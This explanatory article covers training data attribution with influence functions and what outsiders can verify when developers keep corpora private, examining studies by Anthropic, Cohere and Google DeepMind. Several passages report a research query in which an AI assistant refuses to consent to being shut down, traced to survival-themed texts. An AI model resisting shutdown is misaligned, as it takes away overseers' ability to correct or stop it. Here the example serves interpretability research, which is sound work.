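# Publishing evidence of training data attribution without releasing the training corpus

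## What an attribution claim says and what an outsider must check

Training data attribution means estimating how much each piece of a language model's training text affected something the model wrote. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers use attribution to study, for example, whether a model that solves an arithmetic problem has learned a general method or is repeating an answer from its training text, or what kind of text influenced a chatbot to say it would rather stay switched on.

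Most companies that build large models keep their training corpora private. Their researchers may publish an attribution finding with a few sample documents, but outsiders can't repeat the search, as with a study of reasoning in Cohere's models. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the developer who tries to check the finding, has to rely on what the developer released. How much the auditor can check with that material depends on the claim.

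### The influence score

An attribution claim starts from a query, which is a prompt together with the model's completion. The claim links the query to documents, the units of training text that each receive a score. A document may be shorter than a web page. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 512 tokens as documents and applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. In one of its queries, an AI assistant is asked in the prompt whether it consents to being shut down, and it refuses in the completion.

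The influence score estimates the answer to a what-if, which Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* also gives in plain language. If the developer added one more copy of this document to the corpus and trained the model again, how much more or less likely would the completion become? Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once per document, so researchers estimate the answer from the finished model:

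influence of document d on query q = g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(d)

Here g(d) is the document's gradient. It is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and each number records how fast the model's error on the document would change if someone nudged that parameter. The query's gradient, g(q), is the same kind of list for the completion, given the prompt. H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter, which records how sharply the average error over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the corpus pins the parameters down and one more document hardly shifts them. Where it is nearly flat, the same push carries them a long way. Multiplying g(d) by the inverse of H therefore turns the document's push into an estimated movement of the parameters, and multiplying by g(q)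 turns that movement into a change in the completion's likelihood. A positive result means that the document made the completion more likely. (Some papers define one gradient by likelihood instead of error and put a minus sign in front. To get the effect of a single extra copy, one also divides by the number of documents in the corpus.)

On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a document to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries whose scores they plotted had a document above 1. They concluded that a great many documents had each contributed a little to these completions. A published list of top documents may therefore account for only a small part of the total influence.

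For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, so everyone replaces it with a smaller approximation. Grosse and colleagues used one called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. They also added a small constant to keep the inverse stable and counted only the parameters in one type of layer. All of these choices can change the scores.

### Five checks

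Developers who publish attribution claims usually say that certain documents influenced a completion most and that these documents show the model learned something specific. An auditor has five things to establish, and may settle some of them without making progress on the others.

Presence means that the documents were in the training data. Developers filter and deduplicate text between collecting it and training on it, so even an honest researcher can score a page that never reached the model. Questioning the model does little to establish presence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that models have also completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

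To check the computation, an auditor must establish whether the developer calculated the scores as stated. Repeating the calculation requires the model's parameters, the documents and every setting, including ones that look trivial. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) rescaled their gradients to a common length so that a few extreme ones would not dominate. In one experiment on factual queries, 22% of the top-ten results were verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.". They blamed the rescaling, which favours very short texts. An auditor who left out the rescaling would probably get a different list and might wrongly suspect the developer.

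Selection can make the published queries and documents unrepresentative of the rest. Grosse and colleagues noticed that some high-scoring documents looked irrelevant to the query and owed nearly all their influence to a handful of tokens. They marked documents beyond a numerical cut-off as spurious and by default displayed the best one that remained. They also stated the rule, published summaries of the full sets for several queries with the excluded documents marked, and said they did not know whether those documents' high scores were errors or reflected real influence. Less scrupulous researchers could have dropped the documents without saying so. Researchers also choose which attribution method to use. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found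 almost no correlation between the rankings from gradient-based methods and those from methods based on similarity of meaning. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim and omit the negative results from the others.

Coverage concerns the documents that nobody scored. Computing gradients for an entire corpus takes about as much compute as training the model, so researchers score a candidate set, often a small sample. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword filter that kept 10,000 documents per query, and found that it biased the results by excluding documents that share an idea with the query but not its wording. For most of their work they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered documents, but still thought they had likely missed some with more influence than any they showed. The distribution of scores gives good reason to agree,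 because a few documents have very large scores, and a wider search then tends to keep finding higher ones. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scored documents held between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the query.

The last check, interpretation, is whether the documents match the authors' description of them. For the shutdown query, the most influential document for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer named Hal. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw a common theme of wanting to go on existing. Readers need the passages to judge whether that interpretation is persuasive or strained, because the phrase "documents about survival" doesn't give them enough to form a view. Factual queries leave less room for disagreement. In the same experiment that turned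 up the verbless scraps, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 66% of the top-ten documents mentioned just one of the two things that the fact connects (Paris, say, but not France), and only 19% mentioned both, so it would be wrong to describe most of them as "documents stating the fact".

### Ten documents and one query

A small invented case shows how selection can fail while everything on the page is true. A corpus holds ten documents, and the developer scores them all. The prompt asks how far a train goes in two and a half hours at 60 km/h, and the completion is "150 km". Documents A to E explain how to multiply speed by time. Documents F to I contain this very problem with its answer and no explanation, and J is a soup recipe. The developer prints A, B and C with their scores and concludes that the model learned the method and did not lean on the answer. Either of these full rankings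 could lie behind that publication (scores in thousandths):

| Rank | First ranking | Score | Second ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (method) | 90 | A (method) | 90 |
| 2 | B (method) | 80 | B (method) | 80 |
| 3 | C (method) | 70 | C (method) | 70 |
| 4 | D (method) | 50 | F (answer) | 65 |
| 5 | E (method) | 40 | G (answer) | 60 |
| 6 | F (answer) | 20 | H (answer) | 55 |
| 7 | G (answer) | 10 | I (answer) | 50 |
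| 8 | J (recipe) | 0 | J (recipe) | 0 |
| 9 | H (answer) | −10 | D (method) | −10 |
| 10 | I (answer) | −20 | E (method) | −20 |

In the first ranking, the explanations' scores add up to 330 and the answer pages' scores to 0, so the conclusion is correct. In the second, the four answer pages add up to 230 and the five explanations to 210, so the conclusion is wrong. An auditor who confirmed that A, B and C were in the corpus, recomputed their scores and read them in full still could not tell which ranking was the real one.

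Publishing all ten scores would help, but a reader would still not know which documents contain the answer. The second column shows four documents scoring just behind C, which should make a reader curious, but an auditor needs the text, or at least labels from someone trustworthy, to learn that those four contain the answer. And if the developer had scored only these ten documents from a larger corpus, another page containing the answer could score high enough to overturn even the first ranking.

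### What a developer can release

Short of the corpus itself, a developer has roughly seven kinds of thing to offer.

| Item | What the auditor receives | Check it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Document text | The exact wording of some scored documents | Interpretation |
| Identifiers | Web addresses, or positions in a public dataset, that lead to the text | Interpretation |
| Content hashes | Codes to compare with text the auditor already has | Presence |
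| Full score distribution | Every score in the candidate set for a query, not only the highest | Selection |
| Preregistered queries | The queries and planned analysis, published with a date before the results are known | Selection |
| Code | The scoring program and its settings | Computation |
| Records of the training run | Data order, saved copies of the model, logs | Presence and coverage |

A content hash is a short code of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but adding even one space changes the code completely. Nobody can work out the text from the code alone, although anyone who guesses the text exactly can confirm the guess.

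A commitment is a published code, computed from the data, that binds a developer to that data without revealing it. If the developer later reveals the data, anyone can recompute the code and detect a substitution. A Merkle tree allows this check for one document at a time. A commitment shows that the developer had chosen the data by a certain date, but it does not prove that the developer trained on it.

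Both tools depend on exact text, a weakness that Shen and colleagues stress. Two copies of an article that differ by a comma have different hashes, so an auditor learns very little from a failed match.

Shen and colleagues at Stanford University also sort the disclosures that developers make or could make about training data into levels. Level 1 describes the dataset itself, such as its size, sources and processing (1a), and its supply chain, such as who collected, licensed and labelled the data (1b). Level 2 gives access to the data. Membership access (2a) lets someone submit a document and learn whether the corpus contains it, subset access (2b) provides part of the corpus, and full access (2c) provides all of it. California's disclosure statute, AB 2013, requires only level 1 disclosures. A paper that prints its top documents gives a limited form of 2b access, because the subset is very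 small and hand-picked.

Across these levels, they separate two questions about a disclosure. Precision is whether the developer really used the disclosed data, and recall is whether the disclosed data are all the data the developer used. Precision is easier to check, because an auditor can test whether the model predicts the disclosed text better than similar text from outside the corpus. Recall is much harder to check, because the auditor has to know what to look for. Membership access doesn't remove this difficulty, since a "no" is reliable only if the list being queried is complete, and checking that requires the real training data.

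Attribution has two recall problems. The corpus the developer searched may not include everything the model trained on, and the candidate set may be a small part of that corpus. Proving that every document in a committed corpus was scored would solve only the second problem.

### A correct calculation can be a poor estimate

If an auditor recomputes every score and exactly matches the published figures, the auditor has verified that the scores follow from the formula, the model and the documents. Recomputing the scores cannot show whether the method is valid, that is, whether the scores predict what would happen if someone changed the training data.

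The mathematics gives reasons for doubt, because the formula assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. Developers stop training large models early, and many settings may do equally well. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that researchers should keep the quantity they want separate from the approximation they use, since practical influence scores can track something other than the result of retraining. The scores roughly measure how the parameters would shift to fit the document better while staying close to the trained model. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against that quantity rather than retraining, and said they had not examined how well it captures what happens in training.

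A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published the best-known empirical criticism, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models (trained them further on a small dataset) and used several influence methods to trace harmful replies back to the harmful examples. With 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones, the methods picked out a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time for the Llama 2 model, while simply comparing the model's internal states did so 97.7% of the time. The researchers attributed the poor results to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had settled, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour.

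This critique now seems more like an early warning than a conclusive result. The test assumed that the harmful examples must be the influential ones, which favours any method that simply matches examples by similarity. Part of the evidence for the third reason is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but this comparison ignores the direction of the movement, which the formula takes into account.

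Later work has tested the scores against retraining, with mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given grammatical pattern or fact, and confirmed that only the full model had learned it. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples were those sentences. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but no more than 30% for another. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on that second pattern. For facts, the share never passed 35%. Many of the other examples in the top ten were indirectly related to the query. The models were tiny by current standards and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

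In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution scores on four fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the high-scoring examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the replies in the same examples changed the models' behaviour far more, and more than rewriting random examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing examples to rewrite, but they did not reliably predict the effect of having more or less of a document, which is what they are supposed to estimate.

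*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a much more accurate method, which computes influence by differentiating through the entire training run and predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change when its training data change. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating the scores for one query this way takes about as much computation as training itself. The method also works only if training is smooth enough, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tested such scores by retraining, found that their validity depends on the training recipe.

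The accuracy of a MAGIC score holds for one particular training run, with its own random starting values and data order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress that the same corpus can produce different models, and propose measuring how a document shifts the distribution of outputs across runs. They also use this approach to derive influence functions without the old assumptions about the shape of the error, which gives the formula a firmer theoretical basis. An auditor who retrains from a different random start is therefore testing a different claim. Testing the original claim requires the original run's starting values, data order and training data.

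## The Cohere study of reasoning: selected documents, queries and correlations from a private corpus

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence scores to test whether two of Cohere's models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling answers or by applying a method. Laura Ruis, the lead author, expected to find recall when she began the project, but she and her colleagues concluded that the models' approach looks unlike recall and more like applying a method.

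Cohere keeps its corpus private, but the researchers published more supporting material than most, so their study is a good test of how much an auditor can check without it. Ruis and colleagues presented the work in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the abstract there contains the same claims.

### Two hundred rankings

The two models, Command R 7B and 35B, have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The researchers assembled 100 queries for each. Forty are factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is. Another forty are math problems. Both sets include finding the slope of a line through two points, and the smaller model's set adds two-step arithmetic while the larger model's adds linear equations. The remaining twenty are controls that resemble the other queries but contain their own answers, for example "The slope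 of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers went through the training data in order and took six documents at random from each batch (the group of documents that a model processes in one training step). The resulting candidate set had 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They ranked the whole set for 100 queries on each of two models, which produced 200 rankings. To compare long completions with short ones, they divided each score by the completion's information content, a measure of how improbable the completion was under the model that generated it.

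The researchers computed the documents' gradients and the Hessian with the base models, which had only learned to predict text. They computed the queries' gradients with versions that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they left the fine-tuning data out of the analysis. An auditor repeating the calculation for both models would therefore need four sets of parameters, one for the base version and one for the fine-tuned version of each model.

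### What the researchers released

| Part of the study | Released | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | All prompts and completions | Nothing |
| Search for answers | Keywords, and the prompts for the model that helped with the search | Most of the documents searched |
| Documents | Some that contain answers or slope formulas, and some of the highest and lowest for each query | The rest of the candidate set and the corpus |
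| Scores | Every correlation between two queries, and scores for the documents shown | All other scores |
| Models | A later version of the 35B model | The versions that produced the scores |
| Code | Settings, and a comparison with a public program | The code for large models |

The highest and lowest documents are in an online demo, which holds only about 80 documents. The passages in the paper are redacted. Ruis and colleagues removed a username and a date from one web page to protect privacy, for instance, and they shortened other passages. (The excerpts also raise questions of copyright.)

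Cohere trained the public 35B model further after the stage that the researchers studied, so its gradients will differ from those of the earlier version. An auditor who recalculated the scores with the public model could therefore get different numbers even if the published scores were correct.

### How much the 0.99 correlation proves

Ruis and colleagues could not publish their code because it is part of Cohere's internal infrastructure. Instead, they compared it with a public program by using both to calculate scores for a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. They report an average correlation of 0.993 between the two programs' scores. On average, about 47 of the 50 highest-scoring documents were the same for both.

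This is good evidence that they implemented the formula correctly, but the comparison covers only GPT-2, which is less than a fiftieth the size of the smaller Command R model. It also leaves out two shortcuts they needed for the large models, compressing the queries' gradients and dividing parts of the Hessian approximation into blocks. When they added these shortcuts to the GPT-2 calculation, the results correlated with those of their own full version at 0.95 using the 7B model's block setting and 0.93 using the 35B model's. The public program cannot handle more than about a billion parameters, so nobody can use it to extend the comparison to the Command R models.

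In the appendix, Ruis and colleagues compare the 5 million scores from one model with those from the other for each of the 36 prompts the models share. The average correlation was 0.02, and the highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered identically. They infer that the larger model relies on very different training data from the smaller one, which fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on more abstractly related text.

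They may be right, but noisy scores for either model would also push the correlation towards zero. The scores are unlikely to be pure noise, since each model's rankings for different slope problems agree well and six documents with slope formulas reached the top 100 for both models. Outsiders can't check how much of the disagreement is noise, because they would have to recalculate some of the scores and are unable to do so.

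The researchers also checked whether their scores predict the effects of retraining. They fine-tuned another 7B Cohere model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed the 2,000 most influential and fine-tuned again. Accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 57% after they removed 2,000 examples at random. A simpler method that ignores the Hessian did nearly as well, lowering accuracy to 43%. The scores clearly identified examples that mattered for fine-tuning, but the study's conclusions concern pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Ruis and colleagues judged that the same test would take far too much compute at that stage.

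### Finding an answer and failing to find one

The best-known result comes from the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query, the top 0.01% of the candidate set. For the 7B model, the researchers found the answer in these documents for 55% of factual queries and 7.4% of reasoning queries. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

To get these figures, the researchers first divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to reduce noise, then re-ranked the documents. They searched the top 100 by hand, with the help of keywords. They also asked Command R+, a more capable Cohere model, to look for the answer in all 500, and checked its hits themselves. For reasoning queries, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were scattered over several documents.

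The percentages are based on few queries. Ruis and colleagues explain in a blog post that the percentages cover only queries the model answered correctly. The factual set contains 20 of these by design, so 55% means 11 queries. The 7.4% is two queries out of 27. The contrast remains if an auditor divides by all 40 queries in each set, which gives 30% and 5%. The 30% includes one factual question that the model got wrong but whose answer the researchers also found.

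The factual half of this result takes much less evidence to support than the reasoning half. A researcher can show that an answer appears among the top documents by printing one of them. For the question about the tallest mountain, the highest-ranked document, which anyone can read, is a list of trivia that includes the question and its answer. Showing that the answer to an arithmetic problem does not appear would require printing all 500 top documents. For the 40 reasoning queries on one model, that is at most 20,000 documents, or about ten million tokens. Cohere could have made the negative result checkable by releasing these documents, which make up at most 0.4% of the candidate set.

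Without those documents, an auditor can still test the search. The keywords and the instructions to Command R+ are public, so the auditor could hide worked sums among ordinary web pages, run the same search and count how many it misses. If it missed many, the 7.4% would be too low. But no such test can show what was in Cohere's own top 500.

Another weakness of the reasoning result is that answers could be missing from the top 500 documents because they weren't in the sample at all. The researchers therefore searched the rest of the sample for them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found at least one step of the solution outside the top 500. For one query they found the whole solution, in two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. This is fairly strong evidence that the 7B model wasn't relying on those particular sums. For the slope problems and linear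 equations, however, they found only three steps in total. The researchers expect that their keyword search missed some, but for most of these queries the answers may not have been in the sample, which would explain their absence from the top 500.

The released text is more useful when it comes with ranks for several queries. For the arithmetic problem (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document is a worksheet on the order of operations that happens to contain 5 − 3. The same worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, most of which don't require calculating 5 − 3, so it probably matters for something more general, though a reader who saw only its rank for the first problem might conclude that the model had copied the step. A pest-control company's page that explains what maggots are, by contrast, reaches the top ten only for the question about housefly larvae.

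### Correlations that an outsider can reanalyse

The researchers also asked whether the same documents matter for different queries. For each pair of queries, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. The correlation is close to 1 if the documents that make one completion more likely also make the other more likely, and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated. On the 7B model, it averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope problems and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn procedures, since slope problems use the same method with different numbers.

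The Cohere study's correlations for every pair of queries on each model are public, as are the prompts and completions, so anyone can propose another explanation for the correlations and test it. Formatting is an obvious candidate. Two slope solutions by the 35B model with the same wording and layout but different numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two by the 7B model followed the same steps to the same answer, −22, but had different line breaks, and their correlation was only 0.55. An auditor could measure how similar the layout is for every pair and see how much correlation remains after controlling for layout.

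Ruis and colleagues began this work themselves. For each kind of problem, they found the highest correlation with any query that doesn't involve reasoning, then counted how many pairs of problems of that kind had a higher one. For the 35B model, 138 of 190 pairs of slope problems did, but only 34 of 190 pairs of linear equations. The researchers concluded that superficial similarities explain most of the correlations between linear equations. The abstract's claim about procedural knowledge therefore has better support for slopes than for linear equations, and readers can check the count.

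Readers can't check the underlying correlations. The few documents with very large scores could account for much of a correlation across 5 million documents, and the published number wouldn't show it. The researchers call the correlations highly significant, but with so many documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would pass their test, so only the size of a correlation is informative.

A correlation also cannot show what the shared documents contain, so the researchers relied on reading them. They found 20 different documents that give the slope formula, in code or as an equation, among the top 100 documents for the slope problems. At least one of these appeared for 16 of the 20 problems on the 7B model and for all 20 on the 35B. They released some of the documents, including a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line, and few readers would dispute that it demonstrates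 the method.

For one slope problem, the top document for the 35B model is a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse over a Pacific island. Ruis and colleagues printed it, said it seemed unrelated to the query, and added that they had noticed irrelevant documents more often for the 35B model than for the smaller one. Readers still don't know how common such documents are, because the researchers chose most of the released documents for containing an answer or a formula.

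### The evidence about code

The study's last main finding is that code matters for mathematical reasoning. The researchers compared the sources of the highest-ranked documents with those of the training data overall. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers. Its pages were 50 times as common in the top 50 documents for reasoning queries as expected by chance for the 7B model, and 62 times as common for the 35B. Other code was about twice as common as expected among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents.

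An auditor could accept all these numbers and still doubt the conclusion. Code was just as overrepresented among the documents that made the completions less likely. It was also overrepresented for the reasoning controls, which require no reasoning. Perhaps code strongly affects any completion that has numbers or a step-by-step layout. ArXiv papers are a better candidate for a source tied to reasoning, since they were less prominent for the controls. The researchers report the control results in an appendix, so a reader can raise this objection without further data.

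Recalculating the figures would require the source of each document, but the paper contains only charts. These show each source's share as a multiple of its expected share, which conceals how much of Cohere's corpus came from each source. A list of ranks with source labels but no text would have let outsiders rebuild the top-50 counts and compare queries.

### Documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own conclusion, which is that the models may solve these problems by recalling specific documents so rare that the random sample didn't include them. If so, the researchers ranked 5 million documents of little importance and mistook them for the source of the models' ability.

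A hypothetical calculation shows how easily this could happen. The paper doesn't give the size of the corpus, so assume that the sample was 0.1% of it, and that one decisive document was present ten times. Each copy had a 99.9% chance of being left out. If the copies were left out independently, the chance of missing all ten was

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

The document would need about 693 copies to have an even chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance. Even ten copies could matter a good deal. If each raised the log-probability of a completion by 0.5 and the effects added up, the completion would become about 150 times as likely.

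Common kinds of document are much less likely to be missing from the sample. If the same corpus held a million different pages on how to calculate a slope, about a thousand of them would be in the sample. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about the influence of large groups of similar documents, but very little about whether a few rare ones have more influence.

The researchers think the objection is unlikely to be right because the influential documents they found are clearly relevant, and because the sample contained answers to many of the problems but those answers weren't influential. Of these reasons, only the second bears on documents outside the sample. It works well for arithmetic, but the researchers' own search showed that it has little support for slopes and linear equations.

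They also cite the correlations between similar problems. These correlations describe only the documents in the sample, and would look the same if each problem also depended on a few rare documents outside it. Finally, they note that the control queries mostly don't show the same pattern. That counts against a different objection, that the queries merely look alike.

Ruis and colleagues also found that the total influence of the sampled documents was usually lower for reasoning queries than for factual ones, and varied less from query to query. They read this as a sign that the models draw on a broad range of documents when they reason. But the totals would also be low and steady if the sample lacked the decisive documents for every reasoning query.

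The researchers also argue briefly that it is implausible for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. This may be their best argument. Calculations such as 5 − 3 must appear throughout any large corpus, so if a model were recalling them, a sample of the corpus would probably contain some of them.

The slope problems use coordinates from 0 to 100, which allows about 100 million different problems, and most of these have probably never appeared on any web page. The researchers chose the task because both models got at least 80% of them right, so the models can hardly have recalled the complete solutions. They might still have recalled the individual subtractions, of which there are only about 10,000, and combined them.

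So the conclusion is probably right for these simple problems, though partly for reasons unrelated to influence scores. Cohere could test it much more directly by searching the whole corpus for the exact sums in the 40 reasoning queries, scoring every document that contains them, and publishing the number of matches and their scores. Searching text takes far less compute than calculating gradients. Outsiders would still have to trust that the search was complete.

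### What a printed passage proves, and Anthropic's longer lists

An auditor can judge from a document's text whether it is relevant to the query, but not whether the model trained on it. Finding the same page on the web wouldn't prove that either, because Cohere could have found it there too. One of the documents in the blog post comes from RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, and finding it there would at least confirm that the passage is genuine. But redacting even one username changes the content hash, so the auditor would have to search for a distinctive phrase instead of matching the hash.

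An auditor could also test whether the public 35B model predicts the released passages unusually well. The result might be convincing across many passages, but the difference would probably be too small to detect for a single passage that occurred once among trillions of tokens.

Readers cannot verify the document's rank from its text either. If a page is labelled the sixth most influential, they have to trust that number, and they cannot know which documents ranked fifth or seventh.

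In their study at Anthropic, Grosse and colleagues reduced this last problem by printing longer lists. For the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, they printed the ten most influential sequences in full for both the 52-billion-parameter model and one with 810 million, so readers can see how much the two lists differ. The smaller model's top documents include passages about bishops in colonial America and an Israeli coalition government, which have little in common with the query except words such as "continue" and "existing". The larger model's top documents are about characters facing death or farewell. The paper also lists the queries and includes summaries of the influential sequences written by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), which means readers don't have to depend entirely on the researchers' interpretation.

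Publishing ten consecutive documents makes it harder to hide an awkward one than publishing ten that the researchers picked from anywhere in the top 500, but a developer can still hide whatever ranks eleventh. The Anthropic release also contains less that an outsider can reanalyse, with nothing like Cohere's complete set of correlations. It includes neither the models nor the corpus, so an auditor cannot recalculate scores or look for documents the search missed.

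Some newer work avoids these limits. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data. According to Ai2, until then mostly large companies with private data had traced an ability through a model's entire training dataset. MATS, a research fellowship programme, says Matlin and colleagues released all their code, influence scores and saved copies of the models. When they made the model forget the topics with high scores, its performance on the matching test fell further than in their random comparisons. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat that experiment or score the documents that Matlin and colleagues left out.

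## Google's TrackStar study: prompts, outputs and code for a public corpus

A company that keeps its own corpora private can still publish an attribution study of a public one. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two full passes over the English part of C4, a publicly downloadable collection of web text. The English part contains 365 million documents, or about 160 billion tokens.

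The researchers then ranked the documents by their influence on thousands of completions. They scored the entire corpus for each one, whereas the Cohere study scored only a sample. A reader who doubts one of the retrieved documents can look it up in C4. Because C4 contains the text itself, the evidence doesn't depend on web links that may stop working.

### How TrackStar ranks documents

The method, called TrackStar, starts with the gradient g of the query or the document and treats both in the same way:

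G = R^(−1/2) · P · (g / √V), then G divided by its own length

V holds the typical squared size of each number in the gradient, which the training program had already recorded. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating. P is a table of random numbers used to compress the billions of numbers in the gradient to 65,536, while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. R approximates the Hessian. The score is the dot product of the query's result and the document's.

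Chang and colleagues found the final division essential because, without it, long, irrelevant documents with large gradients often ranked highest. The division also makes a TrackStar score a measure of how closely two directions agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Readers therefore can't convert a score into a change in probability, or add up scores to see how much of a completion the top documents explain.

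An auditor could easily miss that recalculating even one document's score for one query requires the full set of queries. Many of the prompts share a template, such as "is located in the following country:", and documents that merely resembled the template kept ranking high. The researchers therefore calculated R for the factual queries partly from the queries themselves, which gives less weight to what the queries have in common. As a result, a document's score for one query depends on which other queries are in the set.

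### What Google released

Google released the prompts and outputs for about 12,300 queries, with a web page for browsing the documents that TrackStar ranked highest. Of these queries, 5,415 are about facts, 966 are about the model's factual errors, and the rest are about common sense, arithmetic and story writing.

In most of these queries, the completion is the correct answer, whether or not the model would have given it. This matters for arithmetic because the model got only 9.7% of simple sums right. The top documents for a sum may show what would push the model towards the right answer, but they usually can't explain the answer it gave.

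Chang and colleagues don't mention releasing the model's parameters, the compressed gradients or the program that computed them. In the slides for a 2025 conference talk, they label the link to their online repository "Results viewer". *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes its version of TrackStar as the first open-source one, so outsiders apparently had no official code to run before then.

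The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, which is a lot to host, but a small subset would have let anyone recompute the published scores. Each compressed gradient takes up about 260 kilobytes, so those of the ten highest-ranked documents for each of the 5,415 facts would fit in about 14 gigabytes, and those of the facts themselves in another 1.4. Readers would still have had to trust that the gradients came from the model.

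### What a public corpus lets an auditor check

An auditor can confirm that a retrieved document is in C4 by searching the corpus for a sentence from the document. Without access to the model, outsiders must still take the researchers' word that Google trained it only on C4.

Coverage is much better than in the Cohere study. The candidate set is the whole training corpus, so sampling can't have left out a rare but decisive document. That possibility was the most serious objection to Cohere's conclusion. But here too, an auditor must trust that the researchers scored everything.

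Readers can also judge more easily how the examples were selected. The researchers explain that they grouped facts into six bands by how often C4 mentions the two things each fact connects, then drew up to 1,000 facts from each band. Because C4 is public, anyone can repeat the count. They also printed the top document for a random sample of queries, which guards against showing only flattering results. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top document is a passage explaining that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Elsewhere they printed an outright failure, in which the top document for the city where Cadillac was formed is a listing for a podcast about comics.

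The most useful check is to search C4 for passages that state a fact and see whether TrackStar's top documents include them. An auditor can do this with public search tools listed by Ai2, without the model or any gradients. Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, and Gecko, a model that compares meanings.

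| Method, searching all of C4 | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

For the last column, the researchers trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved document, measured how much more likely the correct answer became, and averaged the result over the top ten documents. Keyword search was far better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's documents made the correct answer more likely. So an auditor who finds a passage in C4 that plainly states a fact, but isn't on TrackStar's list, hasn't found an error. The auditor also can't see how low TrackStar ranked the passage, because only the top documents are public.

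The researchers used another language model to classify whether each passage states the fact. When they checked 200 of its labels by hand, 13% of the positive labels and 11% of the negative ones were wrong. Outsiders can repeat this step because they have the text.

Readers can't repeat the one-step training test without the model's parameters. The test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it favours TrackStar over keyword search. TrackStar picks documents by comparing gradients, and one training step on a document moves the model in a direction given by that document's gradient. The researchers chose this test because retraining the model without the documents would have taken too much compute.

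### Why the size of the candidate set matters

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues had the methods search 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia for the few that state a given fact (2.5 on average). They measured success by mean reciprocal rank. For each query, one finds the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact, divides 1 by its rank, and then averages the results over all queries. If the ranks for three queries are 1, 4 and 20, the mean reciprocal rank is

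(1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.43

Earlier researchers had found that TRAK, an older gradient-based method, did well on an easier version of this test, with only 300 wrong sentences to rank alongside the right ones for each query. Chang and colleagues' copy of TRAK scored 0.401 under those conditions, similar to the published result. When they had it search all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

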